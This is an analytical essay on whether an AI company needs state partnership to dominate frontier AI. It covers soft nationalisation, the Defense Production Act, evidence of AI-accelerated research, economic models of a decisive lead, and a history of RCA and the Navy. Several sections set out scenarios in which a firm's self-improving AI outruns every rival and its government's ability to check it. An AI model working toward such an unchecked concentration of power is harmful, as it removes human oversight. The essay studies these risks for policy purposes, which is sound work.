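# State partnership and the dominance of a single AI company

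## What dominance means, and what a state can give a company

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few private companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Private investors have paid for most of their growth, while governments have become their customers and regulators, and in some cases have sought to become shareholders. This raises the question of whether a company needs a close partnership with its government to dominate frontier AI.

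Early in 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) fell out with Anthropic over military use of its models. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute made state control of AI firms a public issue, when before it had mainly been discussed by specialists. By July Kalash (2026) was arguing in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation begins with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government orders, and that by this definition it has already begun. Congress has started to react. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defence panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's ownership stakes in private companies. The Democrats, who are about to take over both chambers after the November elections, have promised close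 oversight of the Pentagon's contracts and investments, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Three meanings of dominance

The claim that one company may come to dominate AI can mean quite different things. In the least demanding sense, the company has the best model, and this kind of lead can be short. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes OpenAI's GPT-4 as arguably the most capable family of models for most of 2023. That lead lasted less than a year, and it gave OpenAI no means of stopping other firms from training something better.

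A company with the second-best model can still have the largest market share, because customers also care about price and the trouble of switching. A lead in market share may last longer than a technical one, but governments have long experience with it. Competition authorities can investigate a firm or break it up, and Kalash notes that US regulators have already looked into Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia over competition in AI.

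In the strictest sense, dominance means a lead so large that neither rivals nor governments can check it. No AI company has had one. The usual account of how a company could get one involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The first firm to have AGI could use it for AI research and pull further ahead, and might gain abilities in areas like cyberattack that its own government could not match. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the "decisive advantage" that AGI could give a state. If a company had the same advantage, regulators would have little power to enforce their rules.

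Dominance here means a lead over all rivals, in capability or market share, that lasts long enough for the firm to set terms for others. The state's importance depends on how large that lead is. A company that no government could check would no longer need its own government's consent, but it would have needed that consent in earlier years, while it was building large data centres that the authorities could see and close.

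### From permission to ownership

The weakest form of state involvement is permission, where the state tolerates what a firm does without actively helping it. American AI firms have had a good deal of it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that trained large models to share their safety test results with the government. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government could start requiring firms to apply for permission. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's proposal from the same period also includes an evaluator, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), that evaluator could not stop a release.

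The next step up is for the state to buy the company's products. If the government's orders are early and large, it becomes an anchor customer, a buyer whose demand makes it possible to develop the product. Most contracts are more ordinary. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), a paper for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the government's dealings with the data-analysis company Palantir as a typical case. Research funding pays for work that may not lead to a product, and the paper cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent.

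A state can also supply things that are hard to buy. Infrastructure and permits are the most visible. India, for instance, gives domestic AI developers public funding and access to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Security help may be the hardest to replace. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that a company may need government help to keep its weights from a determined foreign state. A state can also grant legal privileges that let chosen firms do what the law forbids to others. Cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law, but in June 2026 the Trump administration made it possible for munitions makers to work together on supply problems under government-sponsored agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump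 invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

A state can become a shareholder by acquiring part of the firm, as the US government has done with the chipmaker Intel. Direction goes further, because officials decide what the firm works on first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government made suppliers put vaccine-related contracts ahead of other orders. Outright ownership is rare in the United States but has precedents, such as the federal acquisition of the railway company Conrail in 1976, which Cheng and Katzke mention.

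This order ranks the forms by how much control the state acquires, which is a poor guide to how much they help the company. A government that buys 5% of a rich AI firm may give it nothing it lacked. A permit for a power connection gives the state far less control but can determine whether a data centre opens.

The distinction between permission and partnership matters more for the argument. Every company within reach of a working state needs that state's tolerance. If permission counted as partnership, every dominant firm in history would have had a state partner, and the question would be trivial. Permission also explains little about why one firm beats another, because rivals in the same country normally have it too. It affects competition when the state withdraws it from one firm but not the others.

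### The levers of soft nationalisation

In an August 2024 paper, Cheng and Katzke predicted that the US government would tighten its control over frontier AI firms step by step, as seemed necessary for national security, while leaving them in private hands. They called this soft nationalisation. They argued that Washington was unlikely to gather all frontier AI work into a new Manhattan Project, because the work had drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding and involved tens of thousands of people, and several of the leading labs were part of companies worth over $1 trillion each.

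The paper lists thirteen sets of policy levers, grouped under management, operations, security and finance. Each set runs from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, starts with access to monitoring data and ends with officials stationed permanently inside the labs. Shareholding runs from a minority stake, through a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, to a full buyout. The most severe personnel lever amounts to conscripting researchers.

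Two years after the paper appeared, the government has used only some of these levers. Export controls on advanced chips were already in place, and Kalash reports that Washington has since experimented with taking a share of the revenue from strategic chip exports. The government also contracts with AI firms, as the Anthropic dispute shows. It has taken a stake in Intel, but Intel makes chips, not frontier models, and for OpenAI there are so far only reports of talks about a 5% stake. The Pentagon wants to own compute itself and has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, but this is only a request to Congress. The government retreated from mandatory reporting when it dropped Biden's order. Licensing before release, at least in the form Anthropic wants, is still a proposal. The government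 has not bought out a frontier lab or drafted its staff.

So the prediction of gradual pressure has held up better than a prediction of a takeover would have, but it was also easier to satisfy. The milder measures on the list include one-off contracts and reporting duties, which governments use in many industries that nobody would call nationalised. Most of the list describes what the state could take from AI firms, and only a few entries, such as contracts and joint research, would help one of them become dominant.

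### The Defense Production Act

One American law, the Defense Production Act, lets the government both help companies and compel them. Congress passed it in September 1950 to meet the industrial needs of the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Act originally had seven titles. In 1953 Congress let four of them expire, ending the powers to requisition property, set price and wage ceilings, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore have to find the authority elsewhere.

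Title I, one of the remaining parts of the Defense Production Act, lets the president require firms to accept federal contracts and give them priority over other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause real hardship.

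Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for firms that expand production of goods critical to defence. Congress has put at least $13.1 billion into the Act's programmes since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. These sums could transform a small mining company, but they are modest next to the private money in frontier AI. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million are supposed to need an act of Congress, but the safeguards are loose. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarises a decision in which Trump waived statutory requirements to speed up support for petroleum projects.

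Title VII provides for the voluntary agreements that the munitions makers are now to use. The Conference Board, a business research group, describes them as a way to coordinate companies whose joint action might otherwise violate antitrust and contract law. In principle, AI labs could use such an agreement to share security measures.

In the most far-reaching reading of the Act for AI, which Hastings-Woodhouse sketches, the government would use its power over contracts and the distribution of essential supplies to claim the computing resources that frontier training needs. Private firms would have nothing left to train on, so frontier training outside a government project would be effectively banned, without any change in who owns the companies. She adds that lawyers and analysts dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. A milder version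 would affect dominance more directly. If the government gave priority to one company's defence work, and that priority extended to the chips the work required, the company's rivals would have to wait for theirs. Nothing on this scale has happened in AI, though the Pentagon threatened in early 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic.

A president's powers under the Defense Production Act depend partly on what counts as national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* records that Congress has widened that definition over the years. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties now use the law as a general-purpose tool to subsidise favoured industries. A House bill would let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural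 disaster or a public health emergency, and would set limits on using the Act to buy shares in companies. It left committee in April 2026 by 41 votes to 0, but as of August it had no counterpart in the Senate. The emergency condition may be easy to meet, since the president declares national emergencies.

Short extensions are keeping the Act in force for now. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date of most of the Act's powers from 30 September to 11 December 2026, as part of a stopgap budget that became law in early September.

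### How to tell whether the help mattered

State partnership is necessary for a company's dominance only if the company would not have become dominant without it. Suppose a company receives large government contracts and dominates its industry ten years later. It might have done so anyway with private customers and capital, so its success is, on its own, weak evidence that the contracts were necessary.

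Three claims about state partnership are easily confused. The first is that partnership is necessary, meaning that no firm becomes dominant without it. A single firm that did so would refute this claim. The second is that partnership is sufficient, meaning that a firm with enough state backing will become dominant. Evidence against this would be a national champion, a firm that a government selected and supported to lead an industry, that failed anyway. The third and most modest claim is that partnership is an accelerator, meaning that the firm would have become dominant anyway but did so sooner with the state's help.

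Evidence on whether state help made a company dominant has to be indirect, because nobody can rerun history without the contracts. The best evidence comes from comparing the company with its rivals. If several firms had the same help and only one came to dominate, the help does not explain the difference between them, although all of them may have needed it. Timing also matters, because governments like to back firms that are already ahead. Kalash suggests that partnership might also follow success because a large AI company may give the state a small stake as "political insurance" against harsh regulation or a forced break-up. Such a partnership would have contributed nothing to the company's rise.

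It also matters whether the company could have got the same help elsewhere. Money is probably the easiest kind of state help to replace, given how much private capital has gone into AI. Protection against foreign intelligence services and legal priority for scarce chips are much harder to buy privately. If any AI company needs a state partnership, it is more likely to need it for help like this than for money.

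The difference between an accelerator and a necessary condition can also shrink in a close race. In an ordinary market, a firm that arrives a year late can still compete. But if the first company to build AGI could use it to pull away from everyone else, state help that only saved a company a few months might decide who won.

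## Could one AI company become dominant without the state?

On one view, the first company to build AGI could pull away from everyone else without active help from the state, because its own AI would speed up its research and its revenue would pay for the chips. If that is right, a company could become dominant with only its government's permission.

### How a small lead could grow

The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. At today's pace, a lead of a few months makes little difference to most customers. Once AI greatly accelerates AI research, though, the leader gets much more done each month, so the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability.

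A three-month lead becomes a larger lead in capability if both companies progress faster. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a company three months ahead of its rival leads by roughly 4 points. If both progressed five times faster, at 75 points a year, the same three months would put it about 19 points ahead. That is more than the gap between GPT-4, from March 2023, which scores 125.8, and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, which scores 142.3.

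The gap widens while the leader has sped up and the rival has not. Suppose the speed-up begins at a certain level of capability, which the leader reaches in January and the rival in April. Between those months the leader improves at 75 points a year and the rival at 15, so the gap grows from 4 points to 19. After that both firms improve at the same speed, and the gap stays at 19 points. It widens again only if progress keeps accelerating, because the leader then enters each faster stage three months early. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal about 38 points.

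However, the lead in this example never grows when measured in time, because the rival always reaches the leader's present level three months later. To gain lasting dominance, a company would have to use those three months to do something its rivals could not undo, such as buying most of the available chips.

### How fast AI is speeding up research

The factor of five is hypothetical, and measurements so far are much lower. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a higher estimate in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for the study. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models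 have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If a factor of 1.9 applied to both firms in the example, a three-month lead would be worth about 7 points.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports doubts from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who complained about the redactions or noted that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about compute concerned training, so extra spending on experiments could still explain part of the gain. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes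 that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly.

Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, but overall progress only doubled. Either the employees overestimated how much the model helped, or most of the extra work did not lead to better models.

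Even so, there is evidence for the acceleration. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Acceleration by a factor of about two now seems more likely than none, but that is well below a factor of five.

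### Where the lead could leak away

The worked example assumes that chips do not limit either firm. An AI that designs experiments in minutes still needs compute to run them. If compute is the limit, the firm with the most chips may gain more from automated research than the firm with the best model. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress. The blogger TheZvi broadly accepts the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

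The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers can skip the experiments that failed. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, gives the example of OpenAI's o1. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more compute to work through a problem, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train on its answers. If copying cut the rival's delay from three months to six weeks, the 19-point gap would fall to about 9.

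A firm can respond with secrecy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This suggests that much of the company's advantage is know-how, which employees take with them when they leave. A firm can also keep its best models to itself. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased and finished training between July and October 2026. Withholding a model prevents rivals from training on its answers, but it also means the firm cannot sell access to it.

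Theft would hurt the leader more than imitation would. A rival that stole the leader's weights would gain all 19 points at once, as well as the research assistant that had sped up the leader's work. The rival would still need chips to run the model, and US export controls make chips harder for a Chinese firm to get.

Rivals may also speed up at nearly the same time. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to The Random Archivist's personal blog post *2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), a weekly digest, reports that OpenAI has given one of its models its first "High" rating for self-improvement. These are the companies' own claims. If they are accurate, Anthropic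 is not the only company speeding up, and the gap in points between the firms could widen without any of them gaining a decisive lead.

### The advantage of size

A company might also become dominant by growing faster than its rivals. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) describes how revenue pays for compute, which keeps the growth going. Leaving out Google's Gemini, he found that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two firms started with equal revenue and grew at those rates for two years, the faster one would end with roughly eight times the revenue of the other.

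Todd's own numbers give some reason to doubt that size protects the leader, though. When Anthropic began to catch up, OpenAI was larger and so had more revenue to spend on compute, but it grew more slowly.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho gives economic reasons for expecting concentration. AI is software that a firm can sell anywhere, and it could become an input to most kinds of mental work. If the best systems continue to need large amounts of capital and proprietary knowledge, a few firms could control much of the world's cognitive labour. He adds that this depends on how cheaply others can catch up with the frontier. In his scenario, however, the state contributes to the companies' rise. Governments under geopolitical pressure first give AI companies a separate, looser set of rules, which helps them take over other businesses. Security concerns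 then turn the biggest AI companies into public-private partnerships.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, tries to work out when a lead fades and when it feeds itself. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time. His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), in how widely they use AI (z), in hardware (h) and in income (y), all on a logarithmic scale. With simpler letters than his, and without the leader's temporary head start, the equations are:

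- growth of the technology gap = a·x + b·z
- growth of the deployment gap = c·x + d·z, minus a penalty when z exceeds h
- growth of the hardware gap = m·y + e·h

When hardware is scarce, h replaces z in the first equation, because a country learns only from AI systems that it can run.

Most of the model's behaviour depends on *a*, the effect of a technology gap on its own growth. If the follower copies the leader, *a* is negative and the gap shrinks. With *a* at −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If better AI speeds up AI research, *a* can be positive, and then the lead grows whatever the other values are, because Sytsma gives *d* and *e* only negative values.

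The lead can also grow when a is negative, if the learning that comes from using AI (b) and the extra use that comes from better AI (c) are together stronger than the forces that close the gaps. This requires b × c to be larger than a × d. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, b × c is 0.005 and a × d is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In his "development flywheel" scenario, b × c is 0.81 and a × d is 0.04, so the lead grows. Where hardware is scarce, the leader can instead stay ahead by investing its extra income in chips and data centres, at a rate set by m.

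Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values and counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Pathway | How the lead feeds itself | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | 1,942 |
| Hardware reinvestment | Income pays for infrastructure, which improves the technology | 80 |
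| Development flywheel | Wider use brings learning, which allows wider use | 2 |

That is about half of all runs. In about a fifth, the gap closed again, and in the rest it grew slowly, so the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. When investment responded quickly to success, a three-month head start led to a 100-fold gap in 46% of runs, and a two-year head start did so in 62%. A shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years through an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years through accumulation.

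The result of one half is weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because it depends on the range chosen for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight should have had a positive value, which in this model guarantees that the lead is self-reinforcing. More than three-quarters of those roughly 2,500 runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The model therefore shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether AI research becomes self-reinforcing for the leader alone, but it does not establish whether that will happen. Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts. He based the top of the range on the assumption that only the leader automates its research. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do so within months of each other, the difference between them could be close to zero.

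Applying the model to a company requires further assumptions. Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour completely, and he leaves out alliances and third parties. The leader in his model is also an economy with its own government. Companies in the same country share a labour market, and often suppliers, so knowledge probably spreads faster between them than between hostile countries. This would make the value of *a* more negative.

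His tests of how a follower might fight back, which start when the leader is already five times richer, are more relevant to the state's role. A strong policy of cutting the leader off from compute and infrastructure prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Only governments can impose such measures, so if an AI company did get far ahead through self-reinforcing research, its competitors would have few means of stopping it, and its government would have to act early.

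### Could a company outgrow the world?

Forethought's essay takes the argument from growth to its extreme, using the same arithmetic as the three-month example but with a much longer lead. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, and two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so the growth rate itself would rise. The essay calls this superexponential growth. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path, it stays 14 years ahead, but once economies double every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times larger.

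Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they formed a bloc; it would need more than half. According to the essay, the United States could possibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would take the US share to about 70%.

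The most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world, in its author's view, is that technology spreads. The leader has to discover things that others can copy, and American firms would want to sell their products abroad. Stopping them would take a large government effort that the firms would oppose and that would reduce the country's own income. So a country probably could not outgrow the world unless its government deliberately tried to.

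The essay calls the same outcome unlikely for a company but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all cognitive labour, but it would also need factories, machines and robots. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of physical capital. Starting with $1 trillion, the company could pass that figure in nine months if its capital doubled every month. The essay estimates that capital would double once a year just after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after nine months. The author later added that faster doubling seems more likely if AI software first improves itself well beyond AGI.

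A company has one advantage over a country, because it can decide as a single actor which sales would give away too much, while a government would have to restrain thousands of firms. The state is still involved in almost every step of the scenario. The company lobbies for favourable rules, fights antitrust cases and tries to make the government dependent on its services. It also has to keep officials from stepping in while it builds an industrial base with obvious military uses. The company could do this without a partnership, but only if the government allowed it to continue for months or years despite strong reasons to stop it.

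### Investors, suppliers and customers

Some critics object that AGI will come from an ecosystem of firms, and that the leading lab will have to answer to the others. It needs investors to fund its next data centre and cloud companies to rent it compute until that data centre is ready. When OpenAI set out to build more of its own infrastructure to rely less on Microsoft, it took on new obligations to the investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, partly because Microsoft backed him.

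Relying on customers also limits the lab. A hospital or bank can rarely use a general model as it is, so other companies adapt it and keep part of the profit. Serving those customers also takes compute that the lab could have used for research. But a lab that put all its resources into improving its own AI would have less to sell, and investors might not pay for the next round of chips.

This is a good objection to the idea that a chief executive would decide everything alone, but a weaker one to the idea that a single company could become dominant. Investors in the leading company want it to beat its rivals, and a cloud provider that owns part of the company profits from its success. Such partners may slow the company down or demand a say in its decisions, but they have little reason to keep it from winning. Google needs them less, since it designs its own AI chips and pays for its data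 centres with profits from its other businesses. Customers have leverage while they can switch to a similar product, but they would lose most of it if one model were far better than the rest. Even the critics tend to concede that the economic constraints they describe would weaken after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

The ecosystem probably matters most before that point, by making a company's lead visible. Anthropic's warning about accelerated progress appeared in a filing for its share sale, where competitors and officials could read it. A company that has to raise this much money cannot easily keep a breakthrough secret.

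### The race so far

No company has yet come close to pulling away from its competitors. The lead on Epoch's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. At a rate of 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress on the index is about 2 points.

The index is an imperfect guide because it covers only models that outsiders can test. TheZvi notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included, so a company could be further ahead internally than its ranking shows. The argument about speed concerns a later stage, so frequent changes of lead do not refute it, though they make it hard to guess which company would be ahead when that stage began.

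Private capital is abundant, but it does not give one company a clear advantage, because any firm that tried to outspend the rest would face several others with comparable budgets. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77% more than the year before. Not all of that is for AI, but the total is nearly 16 times the $46 billion that the Pentagon has requested for its own AI infrastructure.

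### What money cannot buy

Large data centres need building permits and, in most cases, a grid connection. Public authorities and regulated utilities decide whether to grant these. A rich company can get around a refusal by paying for its own generators or moving the project to a state or country that approves it sooner. Its rivals can do the same, so these requirements are more likely to delay the whole industry than to put one company ahead, unless officials favour one.

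A company can protect itself from foreign spies by hiring good security engineers and limiting who has access to its weights, but it cannot tap a foreign agency's communications, arrest a spy, or threaten another country with retaliation. RAND found that a lab may need government help against a determined state. This matters more if the argument about speed is right, since a single theft could wipe out a lead worth many billions of dollars. But the government might help every frontier lab in the country, which would give the leader no edge over its domestic rivals.

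The company also needs the law to allow its growth and operations. A firm that bought most of the world's AI chips would risk an antitrust case, and one with a dangerous model might lose the right to run it. Way Into AI reports that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI and proposed a power to order shutdowns. Lawyers and lobbyists can delay such measures, but courts and elected officials make the final decision.

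The most extreme risk is that the government seizes the company, and success makes this more likely. Carvalho notes that governments have nationalised factories or taken control of them in major wars, and that AI differs from ordinary industry because its military uses are obvious even in peacetime. Planned Obsolescence describes how, if one company got far ahead, the police and the army might have to depend on its AI, or the company might keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that could threaten the armed forces. A government that saw this coming would have good reason to take control while it still could, so the risk would be greatest shortly before the company became dominant.

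## Radio: the US Navy and the creation of RCA, 1919 to 1932

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its government took over the country's radio stations, and the Navy wanted to keep them after the war. Congress would not agree, so naval officers helped create a private company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which became the country's leading radio company. The Navy helped mainly by putting pressure on other companies, and RCA's strongest protection against competitors was its patents.

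### The fear of British control

Before broadcasting began in 1920, the radio business was sending telegraph messages to ships and across oceans. American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British company, handled nearly all commercial radio traffic in the United States, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941).

The Alexanderson alternator threatened to make the British position even stronger. General Electric (GE) had developed this large rotating machine, which produced a continuous radio wave at a single frequency. Older spark transmitters scattered their signal over many frequencies. *The Continuous Wave* (Aitken, 1985), a history of early American radio, reports that one alternator at New Brunswick, New Jersey, carried most transatlantic radio traffic in the last months of the war.

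After the armistice, British Marconi offered GE $3,048,000 for 24 alternators and wanted exclusive use of the technology. When GE asked for royalties, Marconi offered another $1 million towards development costs. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how news of the talks alarmed the Navy. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and with the alternator it might have dominated long-distance radio too.

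### From public ownership to a private company

During the war the Navy had acquired much of the industry. In 1918 it bought Marconi's coastal and ship stations, along with the patents of Federal Telegraph, a Californian company that made a competing transmitter. The government also let its suppliers use each other's patents without permission, and the owners could only sue the United States for damages. This produced better equipment, but the patent disputes would resume after the war.

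Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted permanent public ownership of radio. Scientists, amateurs and radio companies objected fiercely, and in December 1918 a House committee shelved the bill. Two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Lieutenant Commander Stanford Hooper, then pursued a different plan. On 7 and 8 April 1919 they met GE's leaders in New York and asked them not to sell the alternator to Marconi.

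Bullard privately told Owen Young, who led the negotiations for GE, that President Wilson wanted American control of long-distance radio. Wilson's part did not come under public scrutiny until 1929, after he and Bullard had died, so the evidence for it is largely other people's recollections. GE's directors replied that no American company could buy the machines, but they broke off the talks anyway. Aitken thinks their patriotism was sincere, but doubts they would have agreed without the officers' assurance that a new American company would become the customer.

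GE and the Navy drafted a charter for this company by the end of May. The Navy would ask Congress to give the company a monopoly of long-distance radio and would help it obtain patents, and a senior officer would attend its board meetings. But Daniels worried about creating a monopoly and would not take the plan to Congress. GE could not wait long, because it expected vacuum tubes to make the alternator obsolete within a few years. Hooper later recalled telling Young, "you don't need that charter". He argued that GE had the patents and the machines, and that if it also got the Marconi stations, no competitor could catch up in less than two years.

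American Marconi was in a weak position because the Navy still held its most powerful stations. In July 1919 Hooper threatened to put the New Brunswick alternator into storage before returning the station, which would have stopped commercial radio traffic with Europe. The British directors also feared that Congress would ban foreign control of American stations. On 5 September they sold GE 364,826 shares in American Marconi. At the New York price that spring, the shares were worth about $1.6 million, less than Marconi had offered for the alternators.

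GE incorporated RCA on 17 October 1919, and RCA took over American Marconi's business and staff the following month. RCA's articles of incorporation limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock and required every director and officer to be a US citizen. They also let the board give the government a role in running the company. The board invited Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings, and in January 1920 he approved Bullard.

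### How the patent pool worked

The alternator soon lost its importance. By October 1922 RCA had successfully tested a vacuum-tube transmitter on its routes to Britain and Germany. Vacuum tubes amplified weak signals in receivers too, so whoever controlled the tubes would also have great power over broadcasting.

No company could lawfully make a modern tube without the others' permission. The telephone company AT&T owned the patents on Lee de Forest's three-element tube, but that tube was based on an earlier two-element tube, and RCA had acquired Marconi's rights to it. GE and its main competitor in electrical equipment, Westinghouse, held other important patents. Young told the Senate in 1929 that "nobody had patents enough to make a system".

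In January 1920 the Navy wrote to GE and AT&T asking them to end the deadlock. In July the two companies signed a cross-licence, an agreement to use each other's patents, and divided the radio business between them. AT&T paid $2.5 million for a stake in RCA.

Westinghouse took over a competing radio company, but found that Young had already secured nearly all the transatlantic business for RCA. It then paid $335,000 for patents from the inventors Edwin Armstrong and Michael Pupin, including Armstrong's feedback circuit, and used them to negotiate a large stake in RCA in June 1921. United Fruit had joined RCA that March, bringing the patents of a radio equipment maker that it partly owned.

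The agreements gave RCA the exclusive right to sell the group's receivers. The FCC report gives the division of work and the shareholdings in 1922:

| Company | Role in the pool | Share of RCA votes |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric | Made 60% of the receivers RCA sold | 25.8% |
| Westinghouse | Made the other 40% | 20.6% |
| AT&T | Had exclusive rights to broadcasting transmitters | 4.1% |
| United Fruit | Contributed patents | 3.7% |
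| Others, mostly former American Marconi shareholders | None | 45.8% |

A subsidy would have let RCA charge less, but a competitor with enough capital could have matched its prices. With the patents, RCA could ask a court to stop the competitor from selling at all. The competitor could get around this only by overturning the patents or inventing a tube that did not infringe them. The magazine Radio Broadcast reported that RCA's opponents had little hope of overturning the patents and were spending little on inventing a new tube, so they attacked the company's business methods instead.

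RCA used this power aggressively. It refused to sell tubes to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. In April 1922 its directors agreed to sell to both groups, but only under restrictive licences. Competing operators had to pay a royalty on their business when they leased shore equipment.

The patents gave RCA less control over receivers. RCA's sales rose from about $1.5 million in 1921 to about $50 million in 1924, but it could not keep up with demand. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, and many new manufacturers entered the market. The exclusive rights bound only the companies that had signed the agreements. RCA had to prove infringement in court against any other company, and some manufacturers ignored the patents.

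RCA's position was much stronger in tubes. It controlled the entire market until the two-element patent expired in November 1922 and kept at least half of it for almost ten more years, partly because of its licence terms. From 1927 RCA licensed its patents more widely, and Time counted 34 receiver makers and 14 tube makers paying it royalties. The receiver makers also had to agree to use RCA's tubes, so RCA could keep selling tubes to its competitors after the basic patent expired. The courts held that this condition violated the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, and the Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1931. RCA's share of the tube market then fell.

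### The government turns against RCA

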